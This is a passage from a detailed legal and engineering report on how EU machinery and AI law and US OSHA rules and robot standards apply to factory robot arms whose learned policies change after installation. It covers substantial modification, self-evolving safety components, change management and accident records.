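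Whether the correction is lawful depends on the meaning of "hazardous situations". A workable reading is that learning must not create an exposure that the risk assessment did not accept. ISO 12100 defines the term more broadly, as any exposure of a person to a hazard. Under that definition, the ban would cover nearly all learning beside a worker, because every new route exposes a hand to a moving gripper. The legislators cannot have meant this, since the same annex has requirements for machines whose behaviour evolves.

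The rule on parameters raises a similar problem. Engineers normally use "parameter" for settings such as a speed limit, but the word also covers the parameters of a neural network. Training after every correction changes many of these without anyone reviewing the result. The integrator's best answer is that a separate safety controller keeps the consequences within assessed limits whatever values the parameters take, but this holds only for the quantities the controller monitors.

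A limit on "movement space" is easier to enforce than a limit on "task". A safety controller can confine the arm to a set space, but no standard safety function detects when the arm has begun a different task. The integrator has to find something measurable that separates the old task from the new one, such as where the gripper is allowed to open.

The five-year log applies to safety software, so it need not include every version of a policy that only moves parts. A different section of Annex III requires the machine to collect evidence whenever its installed software changes, but sets no period for keeping it. Keeping policy versions for at least as long as the safety log would help a factory explain an accident.

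### When an update is a substantial modification

A substantial modification turns the person who makes it into the manufacturer. Article 3 defines the term, and an update has to meet all five parts of the definition:

1. Someone changes the machine by physical or digital means.
2. The change comes after the machine's sale or first use.
3. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
4. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
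5. It requires new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or additional measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

The table applies the definition to the three updates from the earlier discussion of validation, assuming that the integrator planned for none of them.

| Part of the definition | The grip shifts by two millimetres | The arm approaches from the left with an edge in front | The arm hands parts to the worker |
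|---|---|---|---|
| Digital change after first use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not foreseen or planned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New hazard or increased risk | No, the jaws still enclose the edges | Yes, a new trapping point and a sharper contact | Yes, a hand is at the gripper in every cycle |
| Requires protection of the listed kinds | No | Depends on the remedy | Yes, if the bench needs a new sensor to hold the arm still during the handover |
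| Substantial modification | No | Uncertain | Probably |

The approach from the left is the hardest case. If the integrator fits new jaws that cover the edge and pads the fixture, the safety control system is unchanged and the update is not a substantial modification. The update becomes a substantial modification if the integrator adds a scanner on the left and connects it to the safety controller. It is doubtful whether setting a height limit for the elbow counts as adding a protective device, because the safety controller already has the function and the integrator only enters a new value.

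Two factories could therefore have the same dangerous update but different legal duties, depending on how they deal with it. This gives a factory a reason to prefer remedies that leave the safety controller alone. Sometimes that leads to better engineering, because the Regulation's prescribed order of measures puts covering an edge above detecting a hand. In other cases, a factory might put up a warning sign where it should have installed a sensor. This would give it no legal advantage, because the definition is based on the protection the change requires, regardless of what the factory installs.

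The binding definition, in Article 3, is narrower than the test described in Recital 26, which is whether "new significant protective measures are required". The elbow limit might count under the recital's wording.

A person who carries out a substantial modification must reassess the affected machinery, declare its conformity on their sole responsibility and keep the documentation for at least ten years. If the change affects only some of the machines in an installation, they do not have to repeat tests on the others.

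The Regulation does not specify who "carries out" a modification that a robot learned. If the factory's engineers train and release a new version, the factory is the obvious candidate. If a robot company sends the same version to fifty factories, it is probably the robot company, even though it has never seen the workbenches where the robots are used. When an arm retrains itself from a worker's pushes, the worker supplies the movement, the employer has switched the learning on and the software makes the change. The Regulation exempts only non-professional users, so it does not expressly exempt the worker. The employer is still the most sensible answer, because it decides whether the arm may learn and has access to the risk assessment.

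An update that falls outside the definition can still be unsafe, and the employer remains responsible for the people at the bench. The Regulation lets countries set rules for protecting workers who use machinery. A separate EU law on work equipment, Directive 2009/104/EC, lists modification work among the events that can require a special inspection.

### Planned corrections

The third part of the definition matters most for robots that learn. Under it, a change that the integrator foresaw or planned is not a substantial modification, however much it affects safety. If the integrator had planned for approaches from both sides, the arm's move to the left would need no new legal assessment, even if someone then had to install a scanner.

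This moves more of the work to the first assessment. To plan for an approach from the left, the integrator has to measure the force on a hand trapped there, deal with the exposed edge and consider where the elbow will go, before the worker has made any corrections. If the integrator plans for the approach but overlooks the trapping point, the bench may have failed to meet the requirements from its first day. The integrator is then responsible for the defect and has to correct it.

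How specific the plan must be is open to argument, because the definition refers only to whether the manufacturer foresaw or planned the modification. An integrator might therefore write "the policy will learn from its users" in the manual and treat every later change as planned. But the integrator also had to assess the hazards of any intended evolution. If the sentence in the manual covers the approach from the left, the assessment should have covered it too. If it did not, the integrator either failed in that duty or did not really foresee the change.

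A safer plan describes a testable range, like the change plans that US regulators accept for medical software. If the plan limits the arm to the right of the fixture, the approach from the left is unplanned, and the factory has to check it against the other parts of the definition.

If the integrator assesses a wide range of behaviour, the factory can retrain the arm freely, but the integrator is responsible for more behaviour and will probably charge for the extra assessment or decline to do it. If the range is narrow, retraining is more likely to make the factory the legal manufacturer of its own bench.

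### What "self-evolving" means

Part A of Annex I lists the machinery and safety components that need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved for the task. The list includes any safety component that performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machinery with embedded systems of that kind. For such machinery, the notified body assesses only the embedded system. If a safety component already went through this assessment when it was sold separately, using it in a machine does not require another.

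A policy that only moves parts does not ensure a safety function, so it needs no outside assessment on this ground. It could need one if the integrator relied on it for protection. For example, if the policy has learned to slow down near the fixture, and the integrator relies on this in the risk assessment to keep the contact force low, the slowing is a protective measure and the policy arguably ensures a safety function. An integrator can avoid this by setting a monitored speed limit and not counting the learned slowing as protection.

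Whether the stricter rules cover a network that stops the arm when it recognises a hand depends on the phrase "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define. Intertek (2025), a company that sells product testing and certification, reads the phrase broadly. It argues that the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from machine learning itself, whether or not the learning continues after the product enters service. On this view, the evolution took place during training, and most components based on machine learning probably fall under the stricter rules. The same article, as it appears at Cristal Standards (2025), acknowledges that only a small subset of AI systems in use keep learning, while the rest have fixed parameters.

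So the broad reading would send many more products to outside assessors, which is in Intertek's commercial interest, but it could still be right. In recital 54, the legislators justify outside assessment by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". The first two apply to a frozen network as much as to one that keeps learning. For example, a hand detector trained on too few pictures of gloves will miss gloved hands even if it never changes again.

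The law's wording favours a narrower reading, under which only systems that can change after training are self-evolving. If every trained model were self-evolving, the term would add nothing to the words "using machine learning approaches". Annex III also refers to an evolution during the machine's life and to a learning phase, which suggests changes after the sale.

Both sides can cite recital 55, which excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network cannot learn while it runs, so it seems to meet the first condition. It may not clearly meet the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense.

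The narrow reading fits the text better, though the broad one fits the reasons that the legislators gave. For the hand detector, the two lead to these results:

| How the detector changes | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| It stays frozen after training | Self-evolving | Not self-evolving |
| Engineers retrain it and release new versions in batches | Self-evolving | Doubtful, because engineers make each change |
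| It changes while it works | Self-evolving | Self-evolving |

Updates released in batches are likely to cause the most trouble in practice. If a detector no longer counts as "self-evolving" once a human reviews each release, a company could avoid compulsory assessment by having an engineer approve every new version, however carelessly. A court might look at how much the engineer actually decides.

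The Commission has planned an application guide meant to prevent diverging interpretations of the regulation, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, an article from CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers. Such a guide can lead authorities to apply the law in the same way, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Even under a narrow reading, a frozen detector may need outside assessment. Part B of Annex I lists devices designed to detect people. Their manufacturers may do without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request) that cover all the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (August 2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, reported that no harmonised standards on artificial intelligence were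 yet available under the Regulation. A company that sells a learned hand detector separately would therefore probably need a notified body on either reading. An integrator who trains a detector for one bench and never sells it separately might not need one, because the listing arguably covers only devices sold as products.

### Approval of a detector that keeps changing

A manufacturer whose product is in Part A can choose among three procedures. In a type examination, the notified body examines the design and a specimen, and the manufacturer then confirms that each unit matches the approved type. Unit verification applies to an individual machine. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and supervises the manufacturer's system for designing, producing and testing its products.

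Type examination is poorly suited to frequent updates. The certificate lasts at most five years, and the manufacturer has to tell the notified body about every modification that may affect conformity and get additional approval for each one, planned or not. A company that retrained its hand detector every week on workers' reports could need about 50 additional approvals a year.

Full quality assurance looks more suitable, because the notified body approves the process that produces each version. The notified body would have to be satisfied that this process catches a detector that has become worse at recognising hands. A process that relied on workers' reports would not be good enough, because workers report needless stops far more often than missed hands. Even this procedure is hard to apply to a detector that changes during operation, because no final inspection takes place between training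 and use.

### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, which sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system in a machine is high-risk if the product must undergo third-party assessment and the AI system is either a safety component or the product itself. Until July 2026, the high-risk requirements were due to apply directly to machinery, so a manufacturer of a learned hand detector would have had to follow both laws.

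The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed this on 27 July 2026 by moving machinery to a second group, to which only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly. One of these, the new Article 60a, lets member states allow testing under real-world conditions. The Commission must write the other requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it can adopt by itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

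The Omnibus also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance does not qualify, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety does, even if its purpose is automation. A policy that moves sharp parts past a worker's hand might or might not qualify. Running it behind a safety controller makes its failures less dangerous, but it could still drop a part.

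The policy on the example arm usually does not meet the second condition, because the bench needs no third-party assessment. The policy is therefore not high-risk, and the delegated act will not apply to it. A bench that also contains a self-evolving hand detector needs assessment by a notified body, but only for the detector, and the AI Act does not make clear whether this makes the policy high-risk as well.

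### What the delegated act has to include

Under the European Union's final text, the new requirements must reflect Section 2 of Chapter III and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act. This list omits two provisions that matter for learning robots.

| Provision of the AI Act | Subject | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 (Section 2) | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Yes |
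| Article 17 | The provider's quality management system | Yes |
| Article 19 | Keeping automatically generated logs | Yes |
| Articles 72 and 73 | Monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents | Yes |
| Article 26 | Duties of organisations that use the system | No |
| Article 43(4) | Changes that the provider determined in advance | No |

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Training the hand detector on workers' reports could create such a feedback loop, because the reports omit most of the hands it missed. A manufacturer could break this loop by testing every version on a fixed set of images that includes the hands earlier versions missed.

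Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a system that keeps learning does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The Machinery Regulation has a similar effect because it does not count a planned change as a substantial modification, but its definition does not expressly require the manufacturer to document the change.

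The omission matters more for a detector with a type-examination certificate, because its manufacturer needs additional approval even for planned changes. The Commission cannot remove this requirement through the delegated act, because its new power covers only Annex III and the approval procedure is in a different annex. A notified body might ease the problem by defining the approved type as a range of versions, with conditions in the certificate. The Regulation allows conditions but does not mention using them this way.

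Article 11, which is on the list, requires technical documentation that includes any predetermined changes. The delegated act could therefore require manufacturers to describe planned learning without giving them the benefit that Article 43(4) provides for doing so.

### Arguments for and against the move

Manufacturers argue that without the change, two laws would impose overlapping requirements on the same detector. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's recitals, and few employ a specialist in AI law. EUROGIP explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the complete machine. The reduction in work may be smaller than this suggests, because the AI Act already let companies build its requirements into their existing risk and quality management.

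Trade unions have grounds to object to this timetable. The Machinery Regulation starts to apply in January 2027, but the AI requirements may not arrive until August 2028. In the meantime, a factory could install a learned hand detector with no specific legal requirement on the quality of its training data. EUROGIP stresses that the general safety requirements still apply during those 18 months. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for other products with high-risk AI to August 2028, so machinery workers are no worse off than others.

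The content of the delegated act is a stronger reason for concern. EUROGIP says that the legislators intended to reorganise the obligations without abolishing them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, is not on the list. Workers who rely on a learned detector to protect their hands would have good reason to want that information. National employment law may provide it, but the protection would then vary by country.

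### Whether ISO 10218:2025 gives a presumption of conformity

Both parts of the 2025 edition are listed under the Directive and give a presumption of conformity with it, but the listing lapses on 20 January 2027. The presumption will continue only if the Commission lists the standard again under the Regulation. CEMA notes that each existing standard will need at least a new annex linking it to the Regulation's requirements.

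If ISO 10218 is not listed, an integrator can still follow it, and can use internal production control because robots are not in Annex I. The technical documentation then has to describe how the integrator's measures meet each requirement. Authorities would no longer have to presume that a bench built to the standard complies, but the force measurements and stopping tests would still be good evidence that it does.

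A new listing would help less with learning than with the rest of the bench, because the presumption of conformity extends only to requirements the standard covers. The standard's software limits can help show that the arm stays within its movement space. But Part 2 contains no procedure for learned policies, so an integrator would have to explain separately why nothing a worker teaches the arm can take it beyond its defined task.

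## United States rules and how integrators deploy learning robots

In the United States, a factory can put the example bench into service without asking any authority, because no federal agency approves industrial robots before their sale or first use. OSHA has no specific standards for the robotics industry, according to its *Robotics* web page. The employer is legally responsible for hazards for as long as people work at the bench. Updating a learned policy therefore starts no legal procedure, but the employer must still keep the bench safe after the update.

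### The employer's general duty

The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires every employer to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. OSHA relies on this requirement, known as the general duty clause, where no specific rule fits.

A published standard helps show that a hazard is recognised. An employer can hardly argue that nobody knew a robot might trap a hand against a fixture when the industry's own standard limits the force of that contact. Serious harm is harder to establish. If an update raises the lasting force on a trapped hand from 135 to 160 newtons, the bench now fails the 140-newton limit, but the squeeze would probably hurt the worker without seriously injuring them, so the general duty may not apply. It probably would apply if the update brought a sharp edge past the worker's face at full speed.

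OSHA also has rules for machinery of all kinds. In their presentation *An OSHA View on Robot Safety*, OSHA staff members Price and Marcinko (2022) report that the agency cited its lockout rule 1,878 times and its machine guarding rule 1,279 times in the 2021 fiscal year. The guarding rule requires employers to protect people near a machine from hazards such as points where moving parts can catch a hand. The commission that reviews OSHA's citations has held that guarding must not rely on workers' skill or attention. If an update makes the arm close a gap on the left of the fixture, telling the worker to watch their left hand would not meet that requirement.

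The lockout rule requires workers to cut off and lock a machine's power before servicing it, which includes adjusting and modifying it. This is awkward for a robot that learns from being pushed, because nobody can correct a running policy with the power locked off. The rule exempts minor servicing during normal production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and the employer provides other effective protection.

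A worker who nudges the arm so that a part reaches the fixture can reasonably claim the exception, with the force and speed limits as the other protection. Forty corrections in ten shifts of 960 cycles is one every 240 cycles, and each one keeps the work moving. But if the worker stays after the shift and repeatedly pushes the arm to teach the next version a new route, the work looks more like setting up or modifying the machine. OSHA expects a person who teaches a robot to do it in manual mode, at no more than 250 millimetres per second, while holding a switch that stops the arm when released. A correction during production both finishes the current cycle and teaches the robot, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

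### A voluntary benchmark

OSHA's robot chapter is not a rule. The law firm Orr & Reno explains in *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* that the agency may still use it as a basis for citations under the lockout rule, the machine guarding rules or the general duty clause. The chapter still refers to the 2012 edition of the American robot standard but advises readers to use the latest one.

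The latest edition is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry group. Its first two parts are the American adoption of the two parts of ISO 10218:2025 and were approved on 21 August 2025, according to The Robot Report. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) says the document grew from 162 pages to 374. In *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification* (Mehta, 2025), Maren Roush, a standards manager who worked with the committees behind both documents, says it now contains more than 30 safety functions, up from two or three in 2012.

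Roush describes R15.06 as a voluntary consensus standard that falls under the general duty clause. An employer can choose another way to protect people, but an inspector can cite the standard as evidence of which hazards the industry recognises and how it controls them. The standard can also become binding by contract. OSHA suggests that employers require compliance in the integrator's statement of work and check it when they accept the installation.

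Roush also says that R15.06 can be used for AI-driven robots because it requires a risk assessment. That is right for a policy that is frozen or that engineers replace in batches, since each version can be compared with the assessment. The argument is less convincing for a policy that changes during a shift, because requiring an assessment does not ensure that any limits will hold regardless of what the policy learns.

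Neither OSHA nor the industry group certifies that a bench meets the standard. The Robotic Industries Association's *Technical Report for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2019), published before the association became part of A3, states that it does not determine whether any robot, manufacturer or user complies. OSHA notes that an outside company can certify a robot's safety functions. A buyer who sees "certified" in a brochure should therefore ask what the certificate covers. If it covers only the arm's monitored speed limit, it remains valid after a policy update but gives no evidence that the arm's new route is safe.

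### Standards written for the factory

Both parts of ISO 10218 are for companies that build robots and robot applications. R15.06 adds a third part, approved on 7 October 2025, for companies that use them. A3 developed Part 3 in the United States, with Canadian experts, because ISO standards do not cover users' duties in detail (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Factories change their layouts and continually modify their robots, so risks often come from how a cell (a robot application and its safeguarded space) is used, reconfigured or maintained. Part 3, which ANSI (2025) describes as guidance for users of industrial robot cells, covers the user's operating procedures, risk management and continuing safety practices.

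Before Part 3, American users had only the 2019 technical report. It explained that the 2012 standard only implied users' responsibilities, and that a technical report could not contain binding requirements. It had sections on equipment modifications and on reviewing the risk assessment, but its section on change management was less than a page long. Part 3 is a national standard addressed to users, including factories that retrain their own robot arms.

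The user standard for mobile robots, R15.08-3, puts more emphasis on change. A3 (2026) published it on 23 April 2026. According to ANSI (2026), it calls for "management of change" for both the robot application and its current operating environment. In industry, this usually means that someone describes a proposed change, a competent person assesses it and a named person approves it before it takes effect.

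Including the environment is useful because a robot can become dangerous when only its surroundings change. A mobile robot may follow its usual route after somebody has stacked pallets beside it, leaving a gap just wide enough to trap a person. The same can happen at the example bench if the factory installs a shelf post beside an arm running a frozen policy. R15.08-3 would cover the arm only if it were mounted on a mobile base, but the factory could use the same procedure for both. The summary does not specify whether a new version of a learned policy counts as a change, but it would be hard to defend a procedure that covered stacked pallets and left out the software that steers the robot.

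The plainest advice on updates comes from the Texas Department of Insurance, which oversees workers' compensation in the state. In a fact sheet, it tells employers to assess the risks before and after installing or updating any robotic system. A factory that released a new policy every week would carry out 104 assessments a year if it followed this literally. It could keep the work manageable by comparing each version with the existing assessment and revising only the entries that no longer fit.

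### After an update, the employer has to act

OSHA advises employers to keep the risk assessment and review it if anything about the robot application changes. Its inspectors should check that each new or modified task has been assessed before workers perform it. At the example bench, the employer would therefore have to assess the approach from the left before releasing that version. If the arm learns to hand over parts, the employer would have to assess the handover before workers take parts from it. There is no time for these assessments if the arm changes its policy during a shift.

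In Europe, an unplanned update that requires certain new protective measures can make the factory the legal manufacturer of its own bench, with a new declaration to sign. Under the general duty in the United States, the employer must deal with any recognised and serious hazard an update creates, whether or not the integrator planned the update and whether the remedy is a padded edge or a new scanner. An American factory can therefore update more often without new legal paperwork, but it may have fewer records of which version was running when somebody was hurt.

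OSHA is unlikely to hear about a policy update. Price and Marcinko say that its inspectors usually arrive unannounced after an injury report or a complaint. Their knowledge of robot standards varies, though they can call on experts and the robot's manufacturer. In 21 states and Puerto Rico, a state or territorial agency does this work for both private companies and public employers, under rules that must be at least as effective as the federal ones. European authorities do not normally hear about a policy update either, although a manufacturer with a type-examination certificate for a learned safety component must tell its notified body about changes that may affect conformity.

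The integrator may not hear about a change unless the contract requires the factory to report it, and the arm's manufacturer is even less likely to hear. Hyundai Robotics' *Validity and responsibilities*, a section of a robot manual, assigns the risk assessment to the suppliers and users of the integrated system and requires them to prevent users from making arbitrary changes to safety devices. A push that retrains the policy does not change a safety device, so that requirement does not obviously cover it.

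More parties share responsibility when a robot company sends one policy to many factories. OSHA recommends a separate risk assessment for each application, even for identical equipment in the same plant, because the robots may take different paths or have different surroundings, such as a wall or a walkway. A version sent to fifty benches therefore calls for fifty reviews. The contract could require the robot company to describe what changed in each version and let each factory delay installing it until someone there has checked it against the local assessment.

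Suppose an arm running a new version of its policy traps a worker's hand on the left of the fixture, and an inspector arrives the following week. Based on OSHA's list of documents for periodic validation, the inspector would probably want to see the risk assessment, the safety settings, the contact test results and the training material. If the factory has force measurements only from the right of the fixture, the documents will show that it never examined the contact that caused the injury. If it also overwrites old versions of the policy, nobody will be able to rerun the version that was controlling the arm at the time.

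### Factories before large robot models

Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020), in *The State of Industrial Robotics*, describe how companies thought about shared workspaces before robots ran on large learned models. They held nine interviews in Germany, France and Italy, with four robot makers (two of them also well-known integrators), two applied research institutes and three large manufacturers. Most interviews lasted one to two hours, and seven included a tour of a factory or research space.

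The companies were divided about robots working beside people. A maker of consumer products called collaborative robotics "slow-motion robotics", but also thought attitudes were changing. Two robot makers said collaborative robotics had limited uses, while a car manufacturer saw many applications. Sanneman and colleagues traced the doubts partly to ISO/TS 15066, whose limits can slow a robot so much that the benefit of sharing a workspace is debatable. One robot maker said touch-sensitive robot skins were coming into use but were too expensive to sell widely.

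The interviewers asked every company about standardisation and the changing role of workers, but none of their seven set questions concerned robots that keep learning after installation. The sample is also small and European, so it is not evidence of what American integrators do now. The interviews do show that the hardware changes slowly. One robot maker put the innovation cycle of an arm at about seven years, and two said that arms typically have to run for at least 16,000 hours. That is four years at the example bench, which runs two eight-hour shifts a day for 250 days a year. A factory that updated the policy every month would run 48 versions in that time on an arm that the integrator had commissioned once.

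### How ready the models are

In a more recent survey, Kube and colleagues graded 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. They drew the criteria from eleven sets of industrial requirements, and no single model covered them all. Two of the survey's three authors work at Siemens, a large supplier of factory automation.

The survey describes five levels of robot control. The fourth consists of broadly trained models that engineers can adapt to a new job with little effort. At the fifth, a robot takes on new tasks from instructions or a live demonstration, much as a human worker does. Kube and colleagues say that reaching the fifth level will require robust adaptation during operation and safe behaviour under uncertainty, among other abilities. They therefore regard dependable learning on the job as not yet achieved, and adaptation by engineers as the state of the art.

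They conclude that progress towards industrial use depends less on success in isolated benchmarks than on building safety, real-time operation and robust perception into auditable systems. A model's low score does not show that a whole installation is unsafe, because a model with no safety provisions of its own can still run behind a validated safety controller. A high score does not rule out hazards either, since the model may still move the robot with a sharp edge facing forward.

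### Freezing, fencing and reviewed batches

American guidance makes three options attractive to integrators who want to avoid certifying a robot that changes by itself. They can freeze the policy, keep people away from the robot, or collect corrections and release new versions only after a review.

OSHA advises employers to test periodically whether the conditions of use are the same as at installation, and freezing the policy is the simplest way to follow that advice. OSHA also recommends a checksum for the safety settings, and the same method can confirm that the policy file has not changed. However, an arm with a frozen policy learns nothing from the worker's corrections.

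Fencing the robot fits regulators' general preference for keeping people and robots apart. OSHA's manual begins its advice on collaborative applications with the question of whether the person needs to be there, and the Texas Department of Insurance recommends separating people from active robots unless the job needs collaboration. Behind a fence, the arm need not stay below the contact limits during automatic operation, so it can move faster and practise freely. But the worker can no longer correct it by hand and would have to use remote control. The fence also has to stop anything the arm might throw, and people still go inside for maintenance.

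In the example, a fence would defeat the purpose of the bench, because the worker and the arm share the fixture. The factory could divide the work differently, for instance by having the arm load fixtures on a turntable that carries them out to the worker. That would need a turntable and extra floor space, and the integrator would have to validate a different application.

Updating the policy in reviewed batches keeps most of the benefit of learning and fits change management, since every version has a date, a description and somebody who approved it. Amin and colleagues' robots already retrain in separate rounds. The methods of Wang and colleagues and of Luo and colleagues update the policy while robots work, but a factory could use them to train a policy in a closed area, then freeze it, test it and move it to the bench.

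Most integrators that use learned policies probably choose one of these arrangements, because the employer remains responsible and the models are not yet dependable at learning on the job. This is an inference from their incentives, since Sanneman and colleagues visited factories too early to observe the choice, and Kube and colleagues graded models rather than installations. But a robot company that promises steady improvement has a reason to send out updates quickly, and no American authority has to approve them first.

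A buyer can find out which arrangement a supplier uses by asking four questions:

1. Do the policy's parameters change at the site, or only in the supplier's laboratory?
2. Who releases a new version, and can the factory refuse it or go back to the previous one?
3. Can a person reach the robot while the policy is moving it?
4. Does any certificate cover the arm, its safety functions or the finished application?

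The answers have to be read together. A supplier may truthfully say that the policy is frozen during operation and still replace it every night. Another may describe its robot as certified for work beside people when the certificate covers only the arm, not the gripper. A supplier that cannot say which version is running at a given site is not updating the policy in reviewed batches, even if its contract says it is.

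### What accident records can show

OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan indicating that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, such as during testing or program adjustments. In one of OSHA's examples, a robot worked as its integrator intended but struck a worker during programming when it made a movement the worker did not expect. OSHA lists the worker's unfamiliarity with the program or its movements as a possible cause. A worker who corrects a robot arm the morning after an update may also not know what movements to expect, even though nothing in the arm has failed.

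Enforcement records cover only a small part of this. According to Price and Marcinko, two citations under the general duty clause from 2020 to 2022 referred to robot industry standards, and in both cases a worker had died. One was struck while working in the path of an automated machine. The other was pinned against a guardrail when a robot completed an automatic cycle, which shows that a barrier can also trap someone. Neither description mentions a learned policy.

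Anyone can search the text of such citations through OSHA's *General Duty Standard*, an online tool last updated with inspection data up to 4 June 2026. Finding a case that involved learning could still be difficult, because an inspector has to describe the hazard, such as a worker caught between a robot and a fixture, but may have no reason to record whether a programmer wrote the movement or the robot learned it. The tool does not cover citations under the guarding and lockout rules.

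*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examines insurance claims, which can include injuries that never lead to an inspection. The claims end in 2020, years before the methods of Luo and colleagues and Amin and colleagues appeared, so they are more useful as a baseline for earlier robots than as evidence about robots that use those methods. The same caution applies to Roush's remark that industrial robots have a much better safety record than other machinery, because most of that record comes from robots with conventional programs, many of them behind fences.

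While few robots learn from the people beside them, even a record with no serious injuries would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose 100 benches like the one in the example each ran 16 hours a day for 250 days without a serious injury. By the rule of three, those 400,000 hours would give 95% confidence only that serious injuries happen less than once in about 133,000 hours. A plant with 67 people each working 2,000 hours a year could still expect about one serious injury a year.
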